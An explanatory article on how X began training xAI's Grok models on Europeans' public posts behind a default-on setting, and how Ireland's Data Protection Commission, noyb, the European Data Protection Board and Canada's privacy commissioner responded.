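# X's use of its users' posts to train Grok, and how regulators responded

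## How X began training Grok on users' posts, and how users found out (2023 to July 2024)

Grok is a family of AI models built by xAI, and also the name of the chatbot that runs on them inside the social network X, formerly Twitter. In July 2024, X users discovered a setting, on by default, that let the company train Grok on their posts. By then, X had been using Europeans' public posts for more than two months. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises X for most of Europe, took the company to court that August and in April 2025 opened a formal inquiry into whether the training was lawful.

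### X, xAI and Grok in mid-2024

Elon Musk controlled both X and xAI, but they were separate companies until they merged in March 2025. X ran the network and held the posts, and xAI, which Musk launched in 2023, built the models. According to SiliconANGLE's *X's new AI training opt-out setting draws regulatory scrutiny* (2024), xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024 at a $24 billion valuation and was putting part of the money into a supercomputer with 100,000 graphics processors. Only X's paying subscribers could use Grok, but the training setting applied to everyone with an account.

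Large language models learn to predict the next word from very large amounts of text, and social networks have short, conversational, constantly updated text that is hard to find elsewhere. According to MacRumors, in *X Training Grok AI On Tweets Without Notifying Users*, X told users that their posts and their conversations with the chatbot would improve Grok's grasp of human language, its accuracy and its sense of humour, and would help keep it politically unbiased. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2024) noted that X and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had both warned that models trained without European data would handle local nuance poorly.

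Grok uses posts for both search and training. When someone asks the chatbot about the day's news, it can look up public posts and use them in its answer, which doesn't change the model. Training does change the model's internal numbers, and deleting a post afterwards does not undo the change. Norton Rose Fulbright wrote that nobody can erase personal data once a model has been trained on it, although a developer can filter the output. But Hamburg's data protection authority has suggested that language models do not store personal data at all.

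Musk had advertised the search function from the beginning. In November 2023 he called Grok's real-time access to X "a massive advantage over other models", in a post that Social Media Today reproduced. The same outlet quoted X's overview of the chatbot, in which the company said that xAI had not pre-trained Grok-1, the first model, on X data, including public posts. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, so the statement did not rule out using X data in later stages. Still, a user who knew that Grok could read posts and had looked up the details had little reason to think it was also being trained on them.

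### What European law asks of a company in X's position

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) defines personal data as any information about an identifiable living person, with no exception for information that person has published. "Processing" includes collecting, storing and using data, so a company that trains a model on named people's posts is processing their personal data.

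The organisation that decides why and how to process personal data is the "controller", and it is legally responsible for that processing. For European users of X, the controller was the company's Irish subsidiary, then called Twitter International Unlimited Company. A controller needs a legal ground, such as consent or "legitimate interests", which allows a use without consent if the use is necessary for a legitimate purpose and people's rights do not outweigh it. Norton Rose Fulbright observed that X appeared to rely on legitimate interests. Whether that ground can support AI training is a matter for the later inquiry.

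A controller that chooses this route must tell people what it is doing with their data and let them object. It may carry on despite an objection if it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. Controllers usually let people object through an opt-out button, and the Data Protection Commission was still reminding people to look for such buttons on 4 December 2026, in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026). People cannot object to something they have not heard of. Norton Rose Fulbright advised that new and unexpected uses call for more prominent information, and that fairness may sometimes require a company to notify people individually and give them time to object before it starts.

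Under the GDPR, a company that operates across Europe deals mainly with one national regulator, the "lead supervisory authority" of the country where it has its main European establishment. X has its European headquarters in Dublin, so its lead authority is the DPC, which has the same role for many of the largest technology companies.

### From the 2023 privacy policy to the July opt-out

X first claimed the right to train AI on user data in a privacy policy that took effect on 29 September 2023. Fortune (2023) reported the change a month earlier. X wrote in the policy that it might use "the information we collect and publicly available information" to help train its machine learning or AI models. TechCrunch credited the discovery to Alex Ivanovs of the website Stackdiary, who regularly read technology companies' terms of service for such clauses. Musk replied on X that the company would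 use only public information and not "DMs or anything private", according to Citi Newsroom. The policy allowed more than that, since the information X collects includes location data, payment details and how people interact with advertisements. Amnesty International immediately objected that X had not explicitly given users the option of agreeing to AI training.

X began using European posts some seven months later. The Data Protection Commission, in *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024), dated the processing from 7 May to 1 August 2024. X made no announcement in May. MacRumors compared versions of X's help page on Grok and found that on 27 June, more than seven weeks after the processing began, X still described training only on people's "interactions, inputs and results" with the chatbot. By 26 July X had added "your X posts" to the same sentence.

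X introduced a dedicated opt-out for posts in mid-July, ten weeks after the processing began. It gave the date as 16 July in its answers to Switzerland's Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner (FDPIC), recorded in the FDPIC's *Conclusion of preliminary investigation X formerly Twitter* (2025). The Journal reported in *X gives undertaking to High Court to temporarily cease processing data* that X had admitted in letters to the Data Protection Commission (DPC) that "a technical mistake" kept the control from reaching everyone immediately. In remarks the DPC later published (2024), Ms Justice Leonie Reynolds, who heard the DPC's application in August, also said that the measures came months after the processing started and that X did not roll them out to all users at once.

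Norton Rose Fulbright wrote that X activated the setting on 7 May, and MacRumors thought it had appeared "around May". But X said in court that in May people could object by making their accounts private or contacting the company, and that the "bespoke opt-out" followed in mid-July. X was defending itself against a charge of acting too late, so it is unlikely to have given a July date for a control it had offered since May. More likely, the law firm confused the date the processing began with the date the setting appeared.

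However, there is some evidence of earlier controls. Pinsent Masons' *Irish proceedings remind firms of data protection obligations when developing AI* (2024), a law firm's report of the same hearing, records X's claim that it had rolled out some opt-out measures in September 2023. Engadget's *X accused of using EU user data to train Grok without consent* mentions a help page on opting out that had existed since at least May, without stating that X had switched the permission on by default. Both accounts are consistent with a July date if the older controls covered conversations with the chatbot and X did not extend the choice to posts until July. The change in the help page between 27 June and 26 July and X's description of the July option as an addition to "existing controls" over interactions with Grok both fit that reading. The DPC told the court that whatever was in place in May was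 inadequate.

Most users learned of this from another user. On 26 July an account called @EasyBakedOven wrote that X had "just activated a setting by default for everyone" without announcing it, and linked to the page where people could switch it off. The post spread quickly, and Windows Central's *Elon Musk calls Grok 'the most powerful AI by every metric'* (2024) reproduced it. If X's own date is right, the setting had been activated at least ten days earlier, although it may have been new to users who had lacked the control because of the technical mistake. X's Safety account responded the same day that all users had "the ability to control" whether Grok trained on their public posts, and that the option was available on the web and would soon come to mobile.

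### The setting

The control was a single checkbox, already ticked. Its text began "Allow your posts as well as your interactions, inputs, and results with Grok", and the permission was for "training and fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model for particular tasks or a particular style. "Inputs" are what a person types to the chatbot, and "results" are its answers. The checkbox therefore covered both material that people had chosen to give an AI system and posts they had written for other people to read, including posts by users who had never opened Grok. This version of the control did not let users refuse one and allow the other.

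Below the checkbox, X said that people's interactions, inputs and results might "also be shared with our service provider xAI". That sentence did not mention posts, although the one before it listed them among the material for training, and xAI was the company that built the models. X now says on the current version of its *About Grok* page that it may share public posts with xAI. The phrase "service provider" suggests a contractor that handles data on X's instructions, which the GDPR calls a "processor". But xAI was developing Grok as its own product. Social Media Today called xAI technically a third party and doubted whether the terms that users had accepted covered such sharing.

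To untick the box, a user had to open X in a web browser, log in, and go through "More", "Settings and privacy" and "Privacy and safety" to a page named "Grok". The mobile app had no such page, so people who used X only on their phones would not come across the setting in normal use.

X said users could also opt out by making their accounts private or by writing to the company directly. Making an account private stopped Grok from training on its posts and from drawing on them to answer questions (Geo News, 2024), so it offered more protection than the checkbox. But it also hid the posts from everyone except approved followers, which would defeat the purpose of being on X for a journalist, a politician or a small business. Users would write to the company only after learning of the training from some other source.

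### Two views of the default

X maintained that it had complied with the law. Heise's *EU user data for AI training* summarised a statement in which the company's government affairs team said X had cooperated openly with regulators since the end of 2023, told users that it used data for AI training, and given them controls. In court, X's lawyers added that users had been able to opt out from the start and that the company had trained on less than 0.001% of Europeans' public posts.

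Critics replied that the setting was of little use to people who did not know they needed it. On the day of the viral post, the Vienna privacy group noyb (short for "none of your business") told The Next Web that X had very likely broken EU law (*Grok chatbot trains on X user data in ‘very likely’ breach*, 2024). The British Open Rights Group called the default a "blatant breach of GDPR" (Yahoo News, *Elon Musk's X accused of AI data grab in ‘blatant breach’*). When noyb filed formal complaints in August, it accused X of "never proactively informing" more than 60 million European users, many of whom seemed to have learned of the setting from the viral post, Fortune (2024) reported. Social Media Today suggested that X had a commercial motive for not telling users, because many might well opt out if they knew, given Grok's record of inaccurate headlines, and xAI would then have less to train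 on.

X's defence is stronger for the period after mid-July, for which it has some official support. The Swiss commissioner concluded that the opt-out satisfied Swiss law and that users shared responsibility for using it, and the DPC accepted in court that X's measures since July were adequate. But Switzerland is outside the EEA, and its commissioner was judging a control that had not existed for the first ten weeks of the training. For those weeks, X can point only to a broadly worded policy from the previous year, whatever controls it had introduced by then, and users' ability to hide their posts or write to the company. An ordinary user probably would not have known to try either of those last two options.

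Meta, by contrast, notified users in May 2024 that it would train AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts, met objections, and postponed the plan at the DPC's request before training began. The DPC was also in talks with X and had looked at a version of Grok in May, but it learned from later correspondence exactly when X had started training on Europeans' posts. The DPC first responded publicly on 26 July, in The Independent's *Irish watchdog ‘surprised’ over X move on user data*. A spokesman said the DPC had been engaging with X on the matter for months, most recently the day before, and was "surprised by today's developments". It had contacted X again and was waiting for a reply.

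## The High Court case and what X promised (August and September 2024)

The DPC went to the High Court in Dublin on 6 August 2024, eleven days after saying it was surprised and waiting for X's reply. It used its power under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 for the first time.

### Section 134 and the start of the case

A formal DPC investigation can end in an order to stop using personal data, but it can take years. Section 134 lets the DPC ask a judge to step in sooner. Under the Irish Statute Book's *Circumstances in which application may be made to the High Court*, the DPC may apply when it considers there is "an urgent need to act" to protect people's rights until it can take other steps. It does not first have to prove that the company has broken the law. The judge can make any order that seems appropriate, including one that suspends, restricts or prohibits the processing,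 or stops the company from sending the data outside the EEA.

The company normally gets notice of the application so that it can oppose it. If the DPC believes the processing must stop at once, it can apply without notice, based on a sworn statement, but an order made this way lasts no more than seven working days.

Some sources date the case to 6 August and others to 8 August because of the notice requirement. According to The Journal's *High Court proceedings launched against X by Data Protection Commission*, the DPC first appeared before Ms Justice Leonie Reynolds on Tuesday 6 August, when she allowed it to serve its papers on X at short notice. The DPC then made its application on Thursday 8 August, with X's lawyers in court. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives 6 August as the date of the court's order, presumably the one allowing short notice, and 8 August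 as the day the DPC "brought an urgent application".

The judge agreed that the application was novel, and the DPC said that no lead authority in Europe had ever taken such action. The most likely reason is that other companies, like Meta, had complied with the DPC's requests. Halpin reported for Reuters that Google had also delayed and changed its Gemini chatbot after consulting the DPC. X had refused and was already training Grok.

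### The hearing of 8 August

The Journal reported that the DPC wanted an order against using X users' personal data to develop, train or refine any machine learning, large language or other AI system. The DPC argued that X was breaching the GDPR, and that the matter had become urgent once X confirmed in letters when the processing had begun. It accepted that X had since added safeguards such as the opt-out, but said a very significant number of X's millions of European users had not had them in time. It also expected X to launch a new version of Grok later in August, trained on Europeans' data, which would make the problem worse. The DPC said X had refused to stop the processing or postpone the launch.

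X's barrister, Shelly Horan, replied that the company had always complied with the GDPR and would oppose the application in full. X called the orders "draconian" and said they would prevent it from carrying out essential functions of the network in Europe, and might leave it unable to provide accounts there at all. The DPC had asked for an order covering every kind of AI system, and social networks also use machine learning to rank posts and catch spam, so the order, taken literally, could have affected much more than Grok. X's objection would have been far weaker against an order limited to the chatbot, which only paying subscribers could use.

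The day before the hearing, X's government affairs account called the order "unwarranted, overboard" and said that it singled out X, Halpin reported. X added that many companies scraped the web to train AI with no regard for privacy, according to Anna Desmarais's Euronews article *Elon Musk hit with nine complaints of breaching EU privacy rules*. X had some grounds for complaint, although other companies' conduct doesn't make its own processing lawful. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *Recent regulatory developments in training artificial intelligence (AI) models under the GDPR* also noted that competitors of X and Meta had already used Europeans' publicly available data.

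Horan asked for an adjournment because the issues were complex and X needed time to answer them. Ms Justice Reynolds was reluctant. An adjournment alone would have let X spend several more weeks using data it had taken while many users had no proper way to object. She said she would need "a certain form of undertaking" first. An undertaking is a formal promise to a court, and a party that breaks one risks being held in contempt.

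In remarks that the Data Protection Commission later published, the judge cited the opt-out's late arrival as a reason for urgency, since X seemed to have accepted that such "enhanced mitigation measures" were necessary. The case ended before she ruled on whether X could lawfully train Grok on the posts.

### X's figure of less than 0.001%

Horan put the share of European users' public posts that X had used to train Grok at less than 0.001%. If X picked posts at random, the chance that it used any particular one was less than 1 in 100,000.

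X could still have used many people's data, because a percentage without a total gives neither the number of posts nor the number of authors. Many users have thousands of posts. If the 60 million European users in noyb's estimate had published an average of 1,000 posts each, a number chosen for illustration, they would have 60 billion posts between them, and X could have used up to 600,000. Those might have come from 600,000 people, about one user in a hundred, or from a few thousand who post constantly. With an average of 100 posts each, the maximum would be 60,000. Posts also mention other people, some of whom have no account and therefore no setting to change.

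The percentage covers only the posts that X used for training. To select them, X may have copied and filtered many more, and copying and filtering also count as processing under the GDPR. This could explain why the DPC referred to a very significant number of users when X cited a tiny share of posts.

X never had to prove the figure. Its papers opposing the order were due on 4 September, according to Halpin, and the case ended that day. A low number might have helped X argue that the intrusion was slight, but X could not have used it to rebut the charge that it gave people the opt-out too late, because that charge does not depend on how many posts X took.

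### What X undertook to do

The court documents are not public, as noyb's founder, Max Schrems, pointed out in Neowin's *NOYB hits X with nine GDPR complaints for bad AI training practices*, so the best evidence of the undertaking is what the DPC published and what reporters heard in court.

According to the Data Protection Commission's 8 August statement, X agreed to suspend its processing, for training Grok, of the personal data in EU and EEA users' public posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. The Journal reported a slightly wider promise that covered any of X's AI systems. Horan said that the processing would stop at 10.30 the next morning, and the undertaking was to last until the case returned to court in September. The 1 August cutoff fell two weeks after X introduced its opt-out, probably because the "technical mistake" had kept some users from getting it on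 time.

On the DPC's wording, the dates refer to when X processed a post. The undertaking would therefore cover a 2015 post that X used for training in June 2024, but not a June 2024 post that X didn't process until the autumn. Halpin and Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Bows to EU Data Protection Demands on Grok AI Scraping* (2024) instead referred to data "collected" between the two dates, which could suggest that only new posts counted. The DPC's description is more likely to be accurate because the DPC was a party to the case.

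On 4 September another barrister for X, Declan McGrath, replaced the temporary undertaking with a permanent one. According to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved*, this meant that the data "shall be deleted and not processed". McGrath said that X had already deleted it. With the DPC's consent, the judge struck out the case and made no further order. The DPC's statement that day said only that X would keep to the August terms permanently, but Bloomberg also reported a commitment to delete. X presumably deleted the copies it had gathered for training, since the undertaking did not require it to remove the posts from the network.

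Many reports described a much bigger concession. Desmarais (2024) ran under the headline *Irish court drops privacy case after X agrees to never use EU users' tweets*. Engadget's *X won't train Grok on EU users' public posts* also reported that X had permanently given up training on Europeans' public posts. Nearly a year later, the law firm Simmons & Simmons was still telling clients, in *DPC 2024 Annual Report* (2025), that X had agreed to "permanently cease processing EU/EEA user data for this purpose".

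These accounts are probably wrong. X's promise was permanent, but it covered only a fixed set of data. The Data Protection Commission's annual report described that set as "an identified body of personal data", and *Firm But Fair*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, referred to "specified personal data". In March 2025 the Swiss regulator, the FDPIC, described X's use of posts to train Grok as the default and said that X offered the opt-out in the EU too. X's European users would have had little need for an opt-out if X had given up training on Europeans' posts altogether.

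The undertaking therefore did not stop X from training on posts that it first processed after 1 August, as long as the users who wrote them had not opted out. X still needed a legal ground under the GDPR, and the DPC had not approved the practice. It is less clear whether X could copy an old post from the deleted set again and use it. A permanent promise not to process that data would seem to rule this out, but X would need a record of which posts it had deleted to comply.

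### Versions of Grok already trained on the posts

Deleting the training copies prevented X from training on them again, but did not change any version of Grok already trained on them. Neither the DPC's statements nor the reports from court mention a promise to withdraw or retrain any such version. They also do not mention a delay to the new version, which the DPC had requested from X before going to court.

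In *X suspends personal data training of AI chatbot Grok*, the law firm RPC called this a potential loophole, since a company might have to delete data but could keep the model it had trained on them. When TechCrunch asked the DPC about this, the regulator replied that its more immediate concern was the processing of Europeans' data, and did not comment on what Grok had already learned. In a separate complaint, Marco Scialdone, a lawyer and university professor, asked for "algorithmic disgorgement", which would require X to delete or retrain the model.

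Retraining a large model is expensive even if only a small part of the data has to be removed, so X could argue that requiring it would be disproportionate for 0.001% of posts. But without a remedy like this, a company can train first, delete the data when a regulator objects, and keep most of the benefit. European regulators considered the status of unlawfully trained models later that year.

### noyb's complaints in nine countries

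On 12 August, four days after the hearing, noyb filed complaints against X in Austria, Belgium, France, Greece, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. (Some early reports, including Fortune's *Elon Musk’s X hit with EU privacy complaints in 8 countries* (2024), left out Poland.) noyb argued that X had no right to use the data of more than 60 million people without asking them. Schrems called consent the "bare minimum" under EU law and said companies in direct contact with their users only had to show them a yes/no prompt, as they regularly did for other purposes. This is a good reply to X's complaint about companies that scrape the web, because X, unlike a scraper, could easily have asked people for consent the next time they logged in.

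In the French complaint, noyb accused X of breaching 16 articles of the GDPR, Desmarais reported. noyb argued that X could not show a legitimate interest in taking so much data and had not disclosed what it would do with it. It also said the training was very likely irreversible, so X would probably be unable to honour erasure requests. noyb asked the French regulator to investigate fully and to ban training on personal data unless users had opted in.

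Norton Rose Fulbright called noyb's list of issues "extremely comprehensive", but said its position on consent was "not universally held". If legitimate interests can justify training, noyb would have to rely more on its other objections, such as X's failure to tell users what it was doing.

noyb also asked the national regulators to use the urgency procedure in Article 66 of the GDPR. Normally they would pass a complaint about X to the DPC, as lead authority. Article 66 allows a regulator to bypass that arrangement in exceptional circumstances and impose temporary measures in its own country, for up to three months.

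The request reflected noyb's distrust of the DPC. Schrems said he understood from the hearing that the DPC "was not questioning the legality of this processing itself" and was concerned with mitigation measures and X's lack of cooperation. In his view, it was acting "around the edges" and avoiding the core problem of whether X could use the data without consent at all.

Schrems overstated his case. The Journal reported that the DPC claimed X was breaching the GDPR and planned to ask the European Data Protection Board, where national regulators agree common positions, to help clarify whether the processing was lawful. Section 134 is also meant for urgent, provisional action, so it was poorly suited to a final ruling on consent. But Schrems was right that the DPC had based its claim of urgency mainly on the late opt-out. When the DPC agreed to end the case in September, nobody had decided whether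 X had a legal ground for the training.

On 8 August the DPC's chairperson, Des Hogan, said that it would continue to examine with other European regulators how far the processing complied with the GDPR. The DPC also told TechCrunch that it had received complaints and would "examine" them, according to GRIP's *X could face sanctions for training Grok on Europeans’ data*. It opened a formal inquiry in April 2025, seven months after the court case ended. The inquiry's stated purpose was to determine "whether this personal data was lawfully processed", which was close to the question that Schrems had accused the DPC of avoiding.

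The complaints have moved slowly. The Austrian regulator rejected the urgency request on 20 August 2024, eight days after noyb made it, and passed the case to the DPC, according to the log in noyb's *C087-01 Twitter International Unlimited Company*. In June 2025 the DPC asked noyb for any correspondence between the Austrian complainant and X's data protection officer from before the complaint, and noyb answered that there was none. According to noyb, the Italian regulator forwarded its complaint in November 2024 and sent questions on the DPC's behalf in July 2025. In 2026, a year and nine months after filing its Dutch complaint, noyb still listed it as pending.

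## The Irish inquiry and the law it must apply (September 2024 to 2026)

On 4 September 2024, the day the court case against X ended, the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for a formal opinion on AI models. It told the Board that national regulators had no common position. For example, the Hamburg authority held that language models do not store personal data, a view that would put a finished model outside the GDPR. The DPC had reason to settle such points early, because other regulators can object to its draft decisions and a dispute over basic principles could delay any case against X. Bloomberg reported that DPC commissioner Dale Sunderland also hoped the opinion would help with complaints the DPC had already received.

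The European Data Protection Board answered on 17 December 2024 with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). National regulators should take "utmost account" of it, but they decide each case themselves. The Board did not rule on X or any other company.

### When a trained model still contains personal data

The Board concluded that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, because researchers have extracted training text from some finished models. It therefore rejected the view that trained models are always anonymous and told regulators to examine each one.

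A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could, deliberately or accidentally, obtain personal data about the people in its training data, either directly from the parameters or by asking the model questions. The regulator must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The standard applies to "any data subject", so a model that would readily reproduce one of its million training posts, with the author's phone number, would not be anonymous even if it could never reproduce the others.

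The company has to supply the evidence, including records of how it filtered the data and tested the model against attacks. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks the company tried. If the records do not convince the regulator, it can find that the company failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

Grok would probably face a demanding assessment because it is open to the public, and the Board expects more testing of public models than of those only employees can use. The Board also said that a model cannot be anonymous if it is designed to use personal data from its training to answer questions about specific people. Grok answers questions about people, but it can look up their posts as it does so, so a tester would have to turn off search to find out what the model itself had retained.

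### The legitimate interests test, applied to X's posts

X appeared to rely on legitimate interests as its legal ground for the processing. The test for that ground covers purpose, necessity and the balance of rights, and failing any part of it makes the processing unlawful.

X should have little trouble showing that its purpose is a legitimate interest. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative, and the Board gave the example of developing a conversational agent to assist users. The interest may also belong to a third party, so X could cite xAI's interest in building Grok. Critics could object that X's 2023 policy was too vague because it referred only to "machine learning or AI models", which could mean anything from a spam filter to a commercial chatbot. The Board expects companies to explain what type of model they are developing, what it should do,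 and whether they intend to sell it. But X could have given the DPC those details privately, and its vagueness towards users matters more for transparency than for whether its interest is legitimate.

The necessity test is harder for X to meet. X must show that the posts would help achieve its purpose and that no less intrusive method would reasonably work as well. X could argue that a chatbot meant to understand current, informal European conversation needs examples of it, and that X showed restraint by using less than 0.001% of public posts. The Board told regulators to pay particular attention to the amount of data, so that figure would help X if the DPC confirmed it.

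But the figure also raises the question of why X needed these posts. According to X, xAI pre-trained the first Grok model without any X data. Critics could suggest using licensed text, posts with the names removed, or posts from users who had agreed instead. X could correctly reply that a small, carefully chosen set of data can make a large difference in fine-tuning, but it would have to show that this happened with Grok.

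X's direct relationship with its users also counts against it. The Board cited a 2024 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on this point, about the Dutch lawn tennis association, which had passed members' data to sponsors. The court observed that the association could have asked its members first. That case concerned disclosure to outsiders, so it does not settle the question of AI training, but it supports noyb's argument that X could easily have asked its users. If the DPC applied that argument strictly, few companies with user accounts could rely on legitimate interests, and the Board did not go that far.

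### What users could expect, and when X told them

The balance of rights depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect when they posted. In X's favour, the posts were public, the people who wrote them had accounts with X, and X's privacy policy had mentioned AI training since September 2023. People who post publicly also know that strangers may read, quote and search their words.

Critics could answer that having a post read by strangers is different from having it used to train a model, especially for someone who posted in 2012. The Board wrote that including information in a privacy policy is not enough by itself to show that people can reasonably expect the training. X's help page weakens the company's position further, because in late June 2024 the page still described training only on conversations with Grok.

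A company can improve its position by adding safeguards, but only those that go beyond what the GDPR requires count. The GDPR gives people a right to object, but this normally depends on their particular situation. The Board therefore treated an unconditional opt-out, offered "from the outset", as an additional safeguard. It also suggested leaving time between collecting a dataset and using it, so that people could object.

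X's opt-out checkbox was unconditional, since users did not have to give a reason. But X introduced it about ten weeks into the processing that the Data Protection Commission took to court, and an objection in late July could not affect training X had already done. This is probably the weakest part of X's case. Its argument is considerably better for posts it first used after the opt-out was working.

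Minors' data is another difficulty. The Board told regulators to consider whether the people affected include children. It also cited a 2023 judgment against Meta. In that case, the Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh users' interests, particularly those of children, given the scale and impact of the processing and the fact that users could not expect it. Meta and LinkedIn later planned to train their AI on adults' data. The DPC's public descriptions of the X case refer to users' posts without mentioning an age limit. X could defend itself by showing that it had filtered out minors' accounts.

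People who appear in other users' posts may have the strongest claim, since those without an X account had no way to opt out through its settings. The Board suggested replacing names and email addresses with invented ones, noting that language model training often doesn't require the real details. X could argue that a passing mention in one post is unlikely to leave any trace in the model. That is plausible for most people, but less so for someone who was the target of thousands of posts.

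### Sensitive posts and the reuse of old ones

Even if X passed the legitimate interests test, it would need a further justification for processing special category data, such as posts that reveal a person's health, religion or politics. The Board did not analyse this problem in detail, but it recalled a rule from the same 2023 Meta judgment. If a company collects a set of data that includes even one sensitive item, and cannot separate the sensitive data from the rest at the time of collection, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set unless an exception applies.

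A small sample would not protect X here. If one post in a hundred revealed something sensitive, a rate chosen for illustration, the chance of finding at least one such post among 1,000 randomly selected posts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%.

X's best answer is an exception for data that people have "manifestly made public", which clearly covers a politician's posts about her party. The Board, again following the court, wrote that regulators must ask whether the person intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the information accessible to the general public. The exception would not help with a post that reveals a friend's illness. X could also show that it filtered out sensitive posts before training. The Data Protection Commission is still raising the issue, and told companies in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that they may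 not use sensitive data for training unless they fully comply with the GDPR.

The Board also did not address when a company may reuse data for a new purpose. Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company that collects data for one purpose generally cannot use it for an incompatible one. X collected posts to run a social network. It could call Grok a feature of that network, while critics could call it another company's product. The DPC is examining purpose limitation in its inquiry, but will have less guidance from the Board on this principle than on legitimate interests.

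### What happens to a model trained unlawfully

The Board partly answered the RPC lawyers' concern that X could delete the posts and keep the model. The Board said that after finding an infringement, a regulator may impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the company to erase the unlawfully used part of a dataset. If that isn't possible, the regulator may order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. Any order must be proportionate, and the regulator may consider the risks to people, the gravity of the infringement, the volume of data, whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible, and whether the company could retrain the model instead.

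How unlawful training affects later use of the model depends on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does, and the company that trained it also runs it, the regulator must judge how far the unlawful training affects the later use. If a different company runs it, that company should have checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found an infringement. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the unlawful training should not affect its later use. The regulator can still act against the company that trained the model for the training itself.

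This gives X a strong reason to argue that Grok is anonymous. It also makes the division of responsibility between X and xAI important. The two companies have since merged, but the DPC still has to work out who was responsible for each step in 2024.

The Board also considered only training that lacked a legal ground, and did not analyse what should happen to a model if the company's fault was a failure to inform people. If the DPC found that X had a legal ground but gave notice too late, it would have little guidance on whether it could act against the model itself. A fine or a reprimand would then be more likely than an order to delete Grok.

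### The inquiry of April 2025

The Data Protection Commission announced its inquiry on 11 April 2025, under section 110 of the Data Protection Act 2018. The inquiry concerns the use of personal data in EU and EEA users' publicly accessible posts to train generative AI models, in particular Grok. The company under investigation is X's Irish company, which was renamed X Internet Unlimited Company on 1 April. The DPC described xAI as Grok's developer but did not name it as a subject of the inquiry.

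The DPC gave no start or end date for the processing it would examine, so the inquiry may cover more than the posts that X promised to delete. It opened the inquiry on its own initiative and so chose the questions itself. They include whether X had a legal ground for the processing, respected purpose limitation and was transparent. The DPC's separate inquiry of February 2026 concerns sexualised images made with Grok, not the use of posts for training.

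The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025*, published in June 2026, records that X had answered several rounds of queries and that the DPC was still gathering information at the end of 2025. The DPC does not appear to have issued a draft decision by early December 2026, twenty months after it opened the inquiry.

### How the DPC treated Meta and LinkedIn

Meta and LinkedIn also wanted to train AI on Europeans' posts, but they told the DPC before they started. Meta informed it in March 2024 and paused its plans in June. After the Board published its opinion, Meta submitted new documents and planned to begin training on 27 May 2025. According to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta responded to the DPC's recommendations by notifying users individually, giving them more time to object, simplifying the objection form, and improving its measures for removing identifying details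 and filtering the model's output.

LinkedIn told the DPC of its plans in March 2025, about eight months before it intended to start. According to the *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025), LinkedIn reduced the types of data it would use and shortened the period it would take them from. It also strengthened its measures to exclude users under 18 and added filters for sensitive material, such as posts about trade unions. The DPC required both companies to report on how well their safeguards worked.

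The DPC did not declare either company compliant. It wrote that it had "not approved, or found compliant" LinkedIn's training, but saw no need to intervene further "at present" because LinkedIn had sufficiently addressed its concerns. The DPC's annual report contains a similar disclaimer about Meta. Both companies could therefore still face a later inquiry or complaint.

Still, the DPC let both go ahead with an opt-out instead of asking for consent. It has said that it wants to treat all AI developers the same way, so it would be surprising if it now decided that X could never train on public posts without consent. It is more likely to fault X for what X did differently, above all for starting before users had a proper chance to object. X could argue that its current opt-out should be tolerated too, but that would help it only with future training, not with the weeks before July 2024.

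### What remains before a decision takes effect

When the DPC has finished gathering information, it must prepare a draft decision and send it to the other European regulators concerned, who have four weeks to raise objections. If the DPC cannot resolve an objection, the Board decides the dispute. A final decision on X before 2027 is therefore very unlikely.

The other regulators may also be able to widen the case. In January 2025 the EU's General Court dismissed the DPC's claim that the Board could not order it to investigate additional issues. That dispute arose from noyb's complaints about sensitive data on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. If the DPC left sensitive posts out of its decision on X, another regulator could object, and the Board could order the DPC to investigate them.

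X could then appeal, and a court must confirm any fine before the Data Protection Commission (DPC) can collect it. The DPC imposed more than €530 million in fines in 2025 but collected only €125,000 that year. Nearly all of the amount imposed was a €530 million fine on TikTok over transfers of data to China. TikTok appealed, and in November 2025 the High Court put the DPC's orders to change or stop the transfers on hold until the appeal was over. TikTok had argued that complying would require irreversible and extremely expensive steps. X could make a similar argument against an order to delete or retrain Grok.

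The DPC has rejected a claim of legitimate interests in another case. In October 2024 it found that LinkedIn could not rely on that ground, or on consent or contract, for behavioural analysis and targeted advertising, and fined the company €310 million. LinkedIn has appealed. Profiling people for advertising differs from training a language model, so we cannot infer from this decision how the DPC will rule on X.

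The law may also change. In 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, as part of a package known as the digital omnibus, to state explicitly that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, provided that people's rights do not outweigh those interests. The DPC's annual report mentions the changes only as a proposal. Even if adopted, they would probably not decide the inquiry, because regulators normally judge conduct by the law in force at the time, and X would still have to answer for the late notice.

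### Canada's investigation

Canada began its own investigation before Ireland did. In February 2025 Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne began investigating whether X had complied with Canadian law in collecting, using and disclosing personal information to train AI, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy commissioner to investigate X’s use of personal data*. He does not appear to have published a result.

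Dufresne's findings of June 2026 dealt with sexualised deepfakes made with Grok. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026) reported that he found violations of Canadian privacy law and recommended that X suspend the function until it had adequate safeguards. The companies disputed the findings. Dufresne could not fine them or compel them to comply, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published his call for a law giving him both powers. Unless Parliament grants them, he would also lack these powers if he found against X on AI training.

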